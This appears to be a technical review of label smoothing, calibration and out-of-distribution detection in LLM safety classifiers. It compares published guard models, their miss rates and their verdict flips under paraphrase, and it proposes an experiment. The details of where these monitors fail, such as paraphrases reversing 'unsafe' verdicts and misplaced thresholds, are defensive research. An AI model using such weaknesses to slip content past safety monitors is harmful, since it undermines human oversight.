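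On ImageNet, a vision transformer reached 74.2% accuracy with hard labels, 75.9% with smoothing and 76.1% with MaxSup. Adding only the error-amplification part of smoothing reduced accuracy to 73.6%. Zhou and colleagues did not test abstention or the detection of unfamiliar inputs, so any benefit for either task remains a prediction.

MaxSup would also make a two-class safety classifier give borderline prompts the same score, so reviewers could not rank them. Setting the average slope to zero gives an ideal score of η − ε when the true risk η is high and η + ε when it is low. At ε = 0.05, every prompt with a true risk between 45% and 55% would score exactly 0.5.

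In theory, negative label smoothing should reverse the harmful effect of standard label smoothing. Xia and colleagues tried it, but their training runs were too unstable for an experiment.

### Logit normalization fails with two classes

Logit normalization reverses much of the harm from label smoothing in image networks without retraining. Xia and colleagues subtract the mean from an image's logits, divide the resulting values v_k by their p-norm, (Σ|v_k|^p)^(1/p), and use the largest result as the confidence score. They choose p on validation data.

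Suppose a three-class network gives two images the logits (5, 3, −8) and (9, 7, −16). The maximum probability is 0.88 for both. With p = 2, the logit vectors have lengths 9.9 and 19.6, so the largest normalized logits are 0.51 and 0.46. Normalization therefore gives the second image, which has the higher top logit, lower confidence than the first. In a smoothed network, the second image is also more likely to be misclassified.

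On ImageNet and Cityscapes, normalization brought the smoothed networks close to the hard-label networks, which gained almost nothing from it. But in one street scene, a large misclassified area still had high confidence after normalization.

Xia and colleagues report no normalization results for two classes, but algebra shows that normalization would remove the only information the system could use to rank its verdicts. Subtracting the mean leaves logits of z/2 and −z/2. Dividing these by their p-norm gives a largest value of 2^(−1/p) for every input, or 0.71 when p = 2. With a single logit, dividing |z| by itself always gives 1.

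Switching to another score based on the same logit does not help. With two classes, the maximum probability and the entropy depend only on |z|, so they rank inputs identically. Energy does the same if the classifier has two outputs whose logits always add up to a constant c. The logits are then c/2 + z/2 and c/2 − z/2, and the energy score is

c/2 + ln(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2))

which rises with |z|. A newly added two-output layer should come close to this case. Cross-entropy gives its two logits equal and opposite slopes, so training leaves the sum of their weights unchanged, apart from any weight decay. Any differences in c between inputs would come mostly from the layer's random starting weights.

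A developer can also misapply the energy score to a one-logit classifier by treating the missing logit as 0. The score is then ln(e^z + 1), which is about 6.0 at z = 6 and 0.002 at z = −6. The system would treat the most clearly harmless prompts as the least familiar.

Smoothing the two classes by different amounts creates another problem for abstention, even in an ideal classifier. If the developer smooths only the safe labels, with a = 0 and b = 0.1, a prompt with a true risk of 1% scores 0.109 and one with a true risk of 90% scores 0.91. The confidence is therefore 0.891 for the first prompt and 0.91 for the second. A reviewer who starts with the least confident cases would see the first prompt before the second, although the first is almost certainly safe and the second is less certain.

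The distance between a logit and its training target may still help identify unfamiliar prompts. At ε = 0.05, the logits of familiar prompts tend to cluster around 2.94 and −2.94. If few training prompts have a logit near 7, an unfamiliar prompt with that logit stands out, even though maximum probability ranks it among the most certain. A detector could flag logits far from both targets, in either direction, but it would also flag some ordinary, very clear cases. None of these studies tests such a rule.

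### Guard models that answer "yes" or "no"

Guard models that read their verdict from a full vocabulary, as *Shieldstral* does, keep information that a single logit lacks. Suppose the logits for "yes" and "no" are 8 and 4 for one prompt and 2 and −2 for another. Both prompts score 0.98 because the difference is 4 each time. If the exponentials of all the other tokens' logits add up to e³ for each prompt, "yes" and "no" together have 99% of the probability for the first prompt but only 27% for the second. The larger share on other tokens may be a sign that the second prompt is unfamiliar.

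A developer could use the combined probability of "yes" and "no" as a warning score or apply logit normalization to the full vocabulary. Smoothing over all the tokens would lower the ideal combined probability to about 90% at α = 0.1 with 100,000 tokens, even for a familiar prompt. A cutoff chosen for a hard-label model might therefore flag every prompt.

### Tests with two classes

Xia and colleagues ran three small two-class experiments. Two used a simple network to predict whether bank customers would accept an offer and whether visitors to an online shop would buy something. The third used a recurrent network, which processes text in order, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

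Label smoothing made abstention worse on all three datasets. On the bank and shopping data, accuracy was nearly the same with and without smoothing, but the networks trained on hard labels got much closer to zero errors when they could abstain often. On the film reviews, the smoothed network made fewer errors overall but more among its most confident predictions.

These results are weak evidence about ordinary safety classifiers. All three experiments used α = 0.6, which gives targets of 0.7 and 0.3 (ε = 0.3). Xia and colleagues chose this level to bring the two targets closer together. They found a smaller effect on the bank and shopping data than on images, perhaps because a simple network can fit such data well everywhere. The networks made few errors on these two datasets, so the estimates could change with another training run.

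None of these studies measures how well a safety classifier trained with label smoothing flags unfamiliar inputs. A direct test would train the same classifier once with hard labels and once with smoothing at ε = 0.05, then compare their AUROC for detecting prompts in a language absent from the training data. It would need to report harmless and harmful prompts separately, so that a change in the mix of classes is not mistaken for unfamiliarity. For abstention, the test should compare error rates at the same coverage, because the two classifiers would accept different shares of inputs at the same confidence cutoff.

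### The dispute over neural collapse

Smoothing also affects the features from which a network computes its logits. In neural collapse, the features of each class converge towards a single point and the class means spread out evenly. With two classes, this leaves two points on a line. Researchers disagree about whether such tight clusters make unfamiliar inputs easier or harder to detect.

Zhou and colleagues measured the clusters in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On validation images, smoothing reduced the average distance within a class from 0.331 to 0.254, but the average distance between all images also fell, from 0.595 to 0.472. The within-class distance therefore fell only from 56% to 54% of the overall distance. On training images, it fell from 60% to 54%.

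The smoothed features were also less useful for new tasks. Zhou and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each network's frozen features to identify bird species. Its accuracy was 70.2% with features from the hard-label network, 64.5% with smoothing and 67.3% with MaxSup. On CIFAR-10, smoothing first appeared to lower accuracy by 6.8 points. The drop shrank to 1.6 points when they searched a wider range of settings for the linear classifier, so part of it came from poor tuning.

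Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) argue in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that tight clusters leave more room between familiar and unfamiliar images. They added frozen layers to encourage collapse near the end of a network and used a separate penalty to keep the earlier features spread out. They then set an energy-score threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted the unfamiliar images that also passed.

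| Network | Unfamiliar images accepted, ordinary version | Unfamiliar images accepted, their version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 94.9% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | 97.4% | 69.7% |
| ViT-T | 90.2% | 83.2% |

A detector that guessed at random would accept 95% of unfamiliar images, so two of the ordinary networks were no better than chance. Harun and colleagues trained all the networks in this comparison with label smoothing (α = 0.1) because it strengthens collapse. The ordinary networks' poor results are consistent with smoothing damaging the energy score, but confirming this would require the same networks trained with hard labels, which the comparison doesn't include.

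Tighter clusters did not always mean better detection in these experiments. The modified ViT-T detected more unfamiliar images than the original, although it was less collapsed by the paper's main measure. VGG17 had slightly tighter clusters with one added frozen layer than with two, but it accepted 87.4% of unfamiliar images instead of 65.1%. Some other property of the added layers must also matter.

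In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion for networks trained on one kind of data, such as satellite images or tissue samples. When all training images come from the same kind of source, features that describe the source don't help to predict the class, so training can discard them. The means of C classes span at most C − 1 directions. After a severe collapse, the features of an image from a different source can fall among those of familiar images because the network has suppressed the directions in which they differ.

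The same could happen to a safety classifier trained only on English prompts. Language would not help it separate safe from unsafe, so fine-tuning might discard the features that make Polish look unfamiliar. With two classes, C − 1 = 1, so a complete collapse would leave a single direction, and a Polish prompt could easily fall near one of the two clusters along it.

To restore the lost features, *Beyond the Class Subspace* trains the network with guidance from DINOv2, an image model trained on a wide range of pictures. On eight datasets, this cut the share of images from other sources that were accepted by 11.6 percentage points for the Mahalanobis detector and 12.9 points for a nearest-neighbour detector. The collapse was incomplete even without that guidance, since unfamiliar images still varied more outside the main class directions than familiar ones did in 38 of 40 tests.

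The two papers also cite the same earlier study by Haas and colleagues, one as evidence that collapse helps detection and the other as evidence that collapse harms it. Part of the disagreement may come from the data. Harun and colleagues trained on 100 varied classes, so the features of an unfamiliar object can differ from every cluster in many directions. A two-class safety classifier has far fewer such directions, so the argument for harm seems more relevant to it.

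Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared three training methods, none of them label smoothing, and found that the best detector depends on how collapsed the features are. Detectors that use class means or the decision boundary did better on more collapsed features, while others did better on less collapsed ones.

### Feature distance after smoothing

Label smoothing does not affect feature-distance detectors when the features are frozen. A linear probe trained with smoothed labels has different weights from one trained with hard labels, but both take the same activations as input. A nearest-neighbour detector on those activations would therefore give identical results with either probe.

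Fine-tuning an encoder with smoothed labels changes its features, which may make feature-distance detectors less effective. In a complete two-class collapse, all the features would lie on one line and the logit z would give the position on it, so feature distance would contain no more information than z. Real encoders don't collapse completely, and none of these studies compares feature-distance detectors on the same network with and without smoothing.

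A developer could keep a frozen copy of the original encoder and measure distances there, though this requires running a second model. Results for DINOv2 suggest this would help mainly with inputs from new sources. Used alone as a detector, it accepted only 1.1% of images from other sources but 81.2% of images from new classes within the same source. A detector built on a general-purpose text encoder might similarly flag a Polish prompt as unfamiliar but fail to flag a new kind of harmful request in English.

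## Measurements of published safety classifiers

Released guard models often make wrong classifications with high confidence, which developers hope label smoothing will reduce. Comparing these models can't isolate the effect of the training loss, because they also differ in data, size, prompt format and safety policy. But the measurements do help distinguish poorly calibrated confidence, which smoothing could reduce, from wrong classifications.

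### Disclosed training losses

Anthropic's output classifier checks a response while the language model is still writing it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, give its training loss, which adds up two-class cross-entropy over all the tokens:

L = λL_next − Σ_t [y ln s_t + (1 − y) ln(1 − s_t)]

Here s_t is the score after t tokens, and y is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 otherwise. L_next is the usual next-token prediction loss, which acts as a regulariser with weight λ.

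This loss uses hard labels but still trains the classifier to give graded scores. If 30% of the training responses that begin "Here is a list of" turn out to be harmful, the ideal score after those words is 0.30. Smoothing at ε = 0.05 would raise it only to 0.32.

Sharma and colleagues also describe a version that replaces s_t with the highest score so far, which they found worked better. Smoothing could have a large effect on this version. Suppose a harmful response has 100 tokens and its highest score, 0.99, comes at token 40. The loss at all 61 positions from token 40 onwards depends on that one score. With hard labels, the slopes of the loss at those positions add up to −0.61, so training raises the logit behind that score. At ε = 0.05, they add up to +2.44, so training lowers that logit even though it carries the strongest evidence of harm.

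Other developers also use forms of cross-entropy. Cunningham and colleagues apply a softmax-weighted loss to logits averaged over neighbouring tokens, and *Shieldstral* uses standard cross-entropy. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, present LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and measures how well a language model can fill them in. It does this once with the label "unsafe" and once with "safe". The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the logit:

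z = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe)

Training applies two-class cross-entropy to this logit and adds a term that rewards accurate reconstruction under the correct label.

The formulas for Anthropic's output classifier and LLaDA-Guard contain no smoothing level. The developers may still have used label smoothing, because papers on image networks have sometimes left it out of their descriptions.

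Good results from a deployed system are weak evidence that its loss function helped. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a language model guarded by classifiers refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. But the classifiers' training data included translations, paraphrases and machine-generated attacks, any of which could explain the improvement.

### Calibration errors that smoothing cannot fix

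*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) measured the calibration of nine open guard models on twelve benchmarks. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on responses. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%.

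In theory, label smoothing could remove only a small part of this error. At ε = 0.05, the ideal score map lowers each confidence score by at most 5 points, so ECE would also fall by at most 5 points if the verdicts stayed the same. Trained networks can change more than the ideal map predicts, as Gemma2-2B did on MMLU, but a guard with an ECE of 28% would need a correction much larger than 5 points.

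Some of the largest calibration errors come from misclassification. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, a benchmark for testing defences, Llama Guard had an ECE of 68.1%, which temperature scaling reduced only to 66.7%. If a guard confidently labels most harmful requests as safe, slightly lowering its confidence improves its calibration a little but does not block the requests.

Other calibration errors may come from underconfidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. If the F1 is for the harmful class, at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than that error rate, since confidence never exceeds 1, so at least 21 points of the ECE must come from underconfidence. Ordinary label smoothing would probably make this underconfidence worse.

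### False alarms, missed harms and ECE

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose language models and four guard models on the same items from existing safety benchmarks. About half the items were harmful. The table gives the guard models' averages over six benchmarks.

| Guard model | False alarms | Missed harms | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
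| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which helps explain why it missed half of the harmful items. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks named after them, so their results may be somewhat too favourable.

Calibration on balanced data may also be a poor guide to calibration in use. With the error rates in the table, 93% of Llama Guard 3's flags would be correct if half of all prompts were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, 10,000 prompts would produce about 66 correct flags and 475 false alarms, so only 12% of the flags would be correct. A confidence of 0.93 in a flag would therefore be accurate on the balanced data but far too high when 1% of prompts are harmful.

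The general-purpose models had ECEs from about 13% to 37%. Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of harmless items, had an ECE of 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items, had an ECE of 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on harmless ones.

These differences show which errors each model makes, but even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a much larger gap between confidence and accuracy on one class than on the other. Suppose a classifier gives every prompt a score of 0.8 for harmfulness, and 80% of the prompts are harmful. Its accuracy is 100% on the harmful prompts and 0% on the harmless ones, so the gaps are 20 and 80 points. Per-class calibration avoids this problem because it groups prompts by the classifier's verdict.

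A classifier with a lower ECE can have confidence scores that are less useful for abstention. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 12.7% and an error rate of 24.7% on the most confident half of its verdicts. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE, 16.8%, but an error rate of only 8.4% on the most confident half.

### Why temperature scaling worked in one study and not the other

Hu fitted one temperature for each general-purpose model and reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE fell from 36.8% to 11.8%. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues applied temperature scaling to guard models, no model's average ECE fell by more than 3.3 points, and MD-Judge's average ECE on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

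The choice of data probably explains much of this difference. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, so the fitting and test data came from the same benchmarks. Liu and colleagues fitted it on XSTest alone and applied it to the other benchmarks. On XSTest, the fitted temperature reduced Llama Guard's ECE from 20.5% to 9.4%. The two studies also tested different kinds of model, which may explain some of the difference.

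A temperature fitted on XSTest is therefore a weak baseline for a guard that will screen ordinary traffic. Label smoothing could look better compared with that baseline than with a temperature fitted on a labelled sample of the traffic.

### A well-calibrated guard without smoothing in its loss

LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75% across seven held-out datasets, compared with 9.51% for Llama Guard 3 and 13.84% for the largest version of Qwen3Guard. On two of the datasets, however, LLaDA-Guard's ECE was about 15% or 16%. Its loss uses ordinary two-class cross-entropy, so a guard can be relatively well calibrated without label smoothing.

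Lek and colleagues attribute LLaDA-Guard's better calibration to scoring the whole text instead of predicting a single verdict word. They also tested the same trained model as an ordinary guard that predicts "safe" or "unsafe" directly. Scoring the whole text raised average F1 by about 4 points across five datasets, but they report no calibration results for this comparison. The comparison also favours whole-text scoring, because the model was trained to score text and not to predict the verdict directly.

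They also measured confident errors, the share of all items that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. Their chart shows a lower rate for LLaDA-Guard than for Qwen3Guard. Label smoothing can lower this rate without changing any verdicts. At ε = 0.10, the ideal confidence never exceeds 90%, so an ideally smoothed guard would have no confident errors.

ECE figures for the same guard also vary between studies. The column for Liu and colleagues covers prompts only, while the other two columns combine prompts and responses.

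| Guard model | Liu and colleagues | Hu | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 16.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 14.4% | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | not tested | 17.8% | 11.9% |

WildGuard was better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 in two of the studies and worse in the third. Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks, but results can differ even on the same benchmark. For ShieldGemma 9B on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses, Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 21%, while Pinneri and Louizos report 48%. The two papers may have used different instructions or different parts of the dataset. A 5-point difference between guards measured in separate studies is therefore weak evidence about the losses they were trained with.

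### Accuracy on new data sources

When the data source changes, a safety classifier may still rank most harmful inputs above most harmless ones but have its threshold in the wrong place. On SafeRLHF responses, ShieldGemma 2B scored 90.9 out of 100 on AUPRC, which measures ranking across all thresholds, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 26.2.

The same problem can reverse a comparison between guards. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard (AUPRC 89.8 vs. 84.5) but had a lower F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (68.9 vs. 77.6). Ideal smoothing leaves the boundary at 0.5 unchanged, so it would not correct a misplaced threshold, but choosing a new threshold on a labelled sample could.

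Liu and colleagues tested guards on answers that ten language models gave to jailbreak prompts. WildGuard's F1 ranged from 80.0% on answers from Llama 2 to 94.5% on answers from Zephyr. Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on Llama 2 to 49.4% on Solar. Small samples and differing shares of harmful answers may explain some of this variation. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards work better on answers from new models when trained on answers from many models, which involves changing the training data rather than the loss.

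A guard's verdict on a response can also depend on the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses first with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones, and asked each guard to judge only the response. With unsafe prompts, the share judged unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It did not rise for ShieldGemma, which uses separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. Clearer instructions may therefore prevent an error that label smoothing would not address.

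Even the order of the answer options can affect a general-purpose model's false-alarm rate. Hu asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer with one letter to flag an item or another to pass it. Swapping the letters reduced the false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 33%.

### Why score variance is a poor measure of stability

Suppose three paraphrases of one response have logits of 3, 1 and −1. Their scores are 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27, so the third gets a different verdict from the other two at a threshold of 0.5. Dividing the logits by 5 changes the scores to 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45. The variance of the scores falls by 92%, but the third paraphrase still gets a different verdict.

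Ideal smoothing has a similar effect, because it multiplies every difference between scores by 1 − 2ε and the variance of the scores by (1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.05, the variance falls by 19% and no verdict changes. Training on paraphrases can also reduce the variance without making a guard more reliable. Developers should therefore count how often the verdict flips.

Flip rates can also be misleading when researchers group responses by score. Pinneri and Louizos sorted responses into confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe groups, then averaged the three groups' flip rates. Temperature scaling reduced this average for six guard models from 36.1% to 21.1%, but only by moving responses between groups. It reversed no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, so it removed no flips.

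### Training on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give paraphrases similar scores. Their method collects a guard's scores for several versions of a response, calculates one target from them and trains the guard to score every version close to that target. It requires no safety labels. Unlike label smoothing, it trains the guard on new wordings, so the guard can learn which changes should not affect its score.

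The choice of target matters because a guard that calls everything safe never changes its verdict. Using the average score as the target made verdict changes rare, but it also moved the guards towards "safe" and reduced their accuracy. The preferred target usually leans towards "unsafe", and it raised accuracy on BeaverTails by about 2.5% on average.

The table shows how often at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict on the original response.

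| Guard model | "Unsafe" reversed, before | "Unsafe" reversed, after | "Safe" reversed, before | "Safe" reversed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% | 36.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% | 50.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% | 46.8% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
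| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% | 35.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

Reversals of "unsafe" verdicts became less common for all six guards, but reversals of "safe" verdicts became more common for five. The trade-off may be worthwhile, because reversing an "unsafe" verdict can let harmful content through.

However, the percentage of "unsafe" verdicts that flip can fall even when the number of flips does not. The smallest counts that match the figures for Llama Guard 3 1B are 31 of 39 before training and 32 of 87 afterwards. If those are the real counts, the number of flips hardly changed, and the rate fell because the guard labelled more than twice as many original responses unsafe.

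Some reversals may also be correct, because the paraphrase may have changed the meaning. A language model checked each paraphrase for this, but on a benchmark with human ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted met the paper's standard for similarity, though stricter settings raised that share. In one example, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country". The second sentence sounds like an insult to immigrants, so a guard could reasonably treat it differently.

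Pinneri and Louizos report that the training reduced ECE by up to 40%, although the largest reduction in their detailed results is about 35%. For Llama Guard 3 1B, ECE fell from 28.3% to 18.5%. For the two Granite Guardian models, which were well calibrated before the training, ECE rose from 4.7% to 8.9% for one and from 8.7% to 12.7% for the other. The best temperatures for these two models after training were below 1, which suggests underconfidence. Label smoothing also caused underconfidence in BERT.

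### The missing experiment

None of these studies of calibration and paraphrasing trains the same guard with and without label smoothing. LeanGuard was trained both ways and had almost the same F1, but F1 at one threshold can't show whether smoothing changed the scores or made the verdicts more stable.

A direct experiment would use one guard with a single logit, so that smoothing cannot spread over a whole vocabulary. Researchers would train it at ε = 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, with five random seeds per level. All 25 runs would use the same data, in the same order for runs that share a seed.

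Several seeds are necessary because the effect may be small. If F1 varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.32 points. A gain of 0.2 points could then easily be due to chance, while a gain of 1 point would be more convincing.

Each trained model also needs its own threshold, because a fixed threshold of 0.9 would in theory make the smoothed guards more permissive. Researchers could set each threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on a separate sample of harmless prompts. With 10,000 such prompts, the uncertainty in that rate is about 0.1 percentage points.

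At these thresholds, researchers could check whether smoothing moved the boundary by comparing how often guards disagree. Suppose two hard-label guards trained with different seeds disagree on 3% of prompts. If a hard-label guard and a smoothed one also disagree on about 3%, smoothing has changed no more verdicts than a new seed would. If they disagree on 8%, researchers could then check which guard is right more often.

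To test guards on paraphrases, researchers should use the same harmful and harmless originals for every model and check by hand that each paraphrase keeps its original's meaning. They should count every flip between a harmful original and its paraphrases, including flips where the guard got the original wrong. Otherwise, a guard's flip rate could fall just because it calls more originals unsafe. They should also report how often the guard gets every version of a prompt right, since a guard that gets every version wrong never flips either.

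Tests on new data should leave entire sources out of training, such as all prompts from one website or all responses from one language model. Researchers should report results both with the original threshold and with one refitted on a small labelled sample. If smoothing helps only with the original threshold, it has mainly shifted the scores.

For adversarial edits, the attack should lower the logit directly, and researchers should also test each guard on edits that fooled the others.

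Calibration tests should compare every smoothed guard with a hard-label guard after temperature scaling, using the original labels and a realistic share of harmful prompts. The computation should be manageable, since Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned guards of up to 9 billion parameters on a single GPU, and a smaller text classifier would need less computing power for each of the 25 runs.
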